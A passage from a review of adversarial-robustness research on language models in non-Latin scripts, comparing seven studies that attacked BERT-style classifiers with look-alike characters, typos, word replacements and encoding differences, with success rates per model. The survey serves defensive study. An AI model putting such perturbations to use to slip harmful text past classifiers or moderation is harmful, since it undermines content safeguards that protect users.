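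China has two national standards for encoding Tibetan characters, a basic set and an extended one, so the same text can be encoded in two ways. A model trained mainly on one encoding might misread the other, but none of these studies has tested this as an attack.

### Thai, Khmer, Hebrew, Urdu, Japanese, Korean and Amharic

For these languages, the available studies mostly concern noise. Kaing and colleagues tested translation from Thai and Khmer with look-alike marks. MulTypo includes Hebrew, but in fewer than three of its five tasks. The Japanese study published in 2026 covers typing errors, including those made with input methods, the programs that turn typed letters into Japanese characters. The Korean study covers typos in the individual letters inside syllable blocks.

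The ByT5 paper included Urdu and Thai in its noise tests but reported no separate figures for them. For Amharic, Lent cites researchers who documented how people exploit weak language technology to push harmful content to users in Ethiopia. This is evidence of a practical risk, but it does not measure how well models handle altered Amharic spelling.

### Can the studies be compared?

The next table compares seven studies that attacked models in non-Latin scripts.

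| Study | Language | Models | How it limits or counts changes | Check of the altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Chinese | BERT, RoBERTa | words | 4 people rated fit with the label and fluency |
| Alshemali and Kalita | Arabic | Bi-LSTM, CNN, BERT, XLNet | letters in one word | cited research on English readers |
| Laatyaoui and Saber | Arabic | English BERT, AraBERT | words | 20 people looked for alterations |
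| Cao and colleagues, TSAttacker | Tibetan | CINO | syllables | edit distance |
| Cao and colleagues, AdvTS | Tibetan | Tibetan-BERT, CINO | share of text length | 3 people rated acceptability |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 12 Indian languages | IndicBERTv2, MuRIL, XLM-R, mBERT | one character per word | 3 people per language labelled texts, in two languages |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Bangla | BanglaBERT, BanglishBERT, XLM-R, MuRIL, IndicBERTv2 | tokens, in one attack | LaBSE similarity |

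All seven studies include a sentiment task, but the texts range from book reviews to social media comments, and Ahmed and colleagues use three labels while the others use two. No model appears in all seven. Four studies asked native speakers about the altered texts, and each asked a different question. Only Ghosh and colleagues had people label the texts from scratch, which is the most direct way to check whether an attack has changed what a reader understands. Comparing success rates from different rows therefore cannot show that one script is more vulnerable than another.

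The last two studies are the most comparable, since they share three models and both cover Bengali, but they rank the models differently. MuRIL was the most robust model against Ahmed and colleagues' word replacements. The BAE attack succeeded on 40.2% of its texts, compared with 57.7% of IndicBERTv2's. But MuRIL did worse than IndicBERTv2 against Ghosh and colleagues' character edits. Averaged over the languages, edits that used similar-looking characters changed about 73% of MuRIL's correct answers and 51% of IndicBERTv2's, even though they altered fewer words in MuRIL's texts.

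Ahmed and colleagues suggest that MuRIL's broad subword vocabulary protects it. The same vocabulary may be a weakness when a misspelling breaks a familiar word into pieces, but neither study tested this. The rankings could also differ because Ahmed and colleagues had already trained their models on attacked texts. Running both sets of attacks on the same Bengali texts, using the same models without that training, would separate these explanations without requiring new data.
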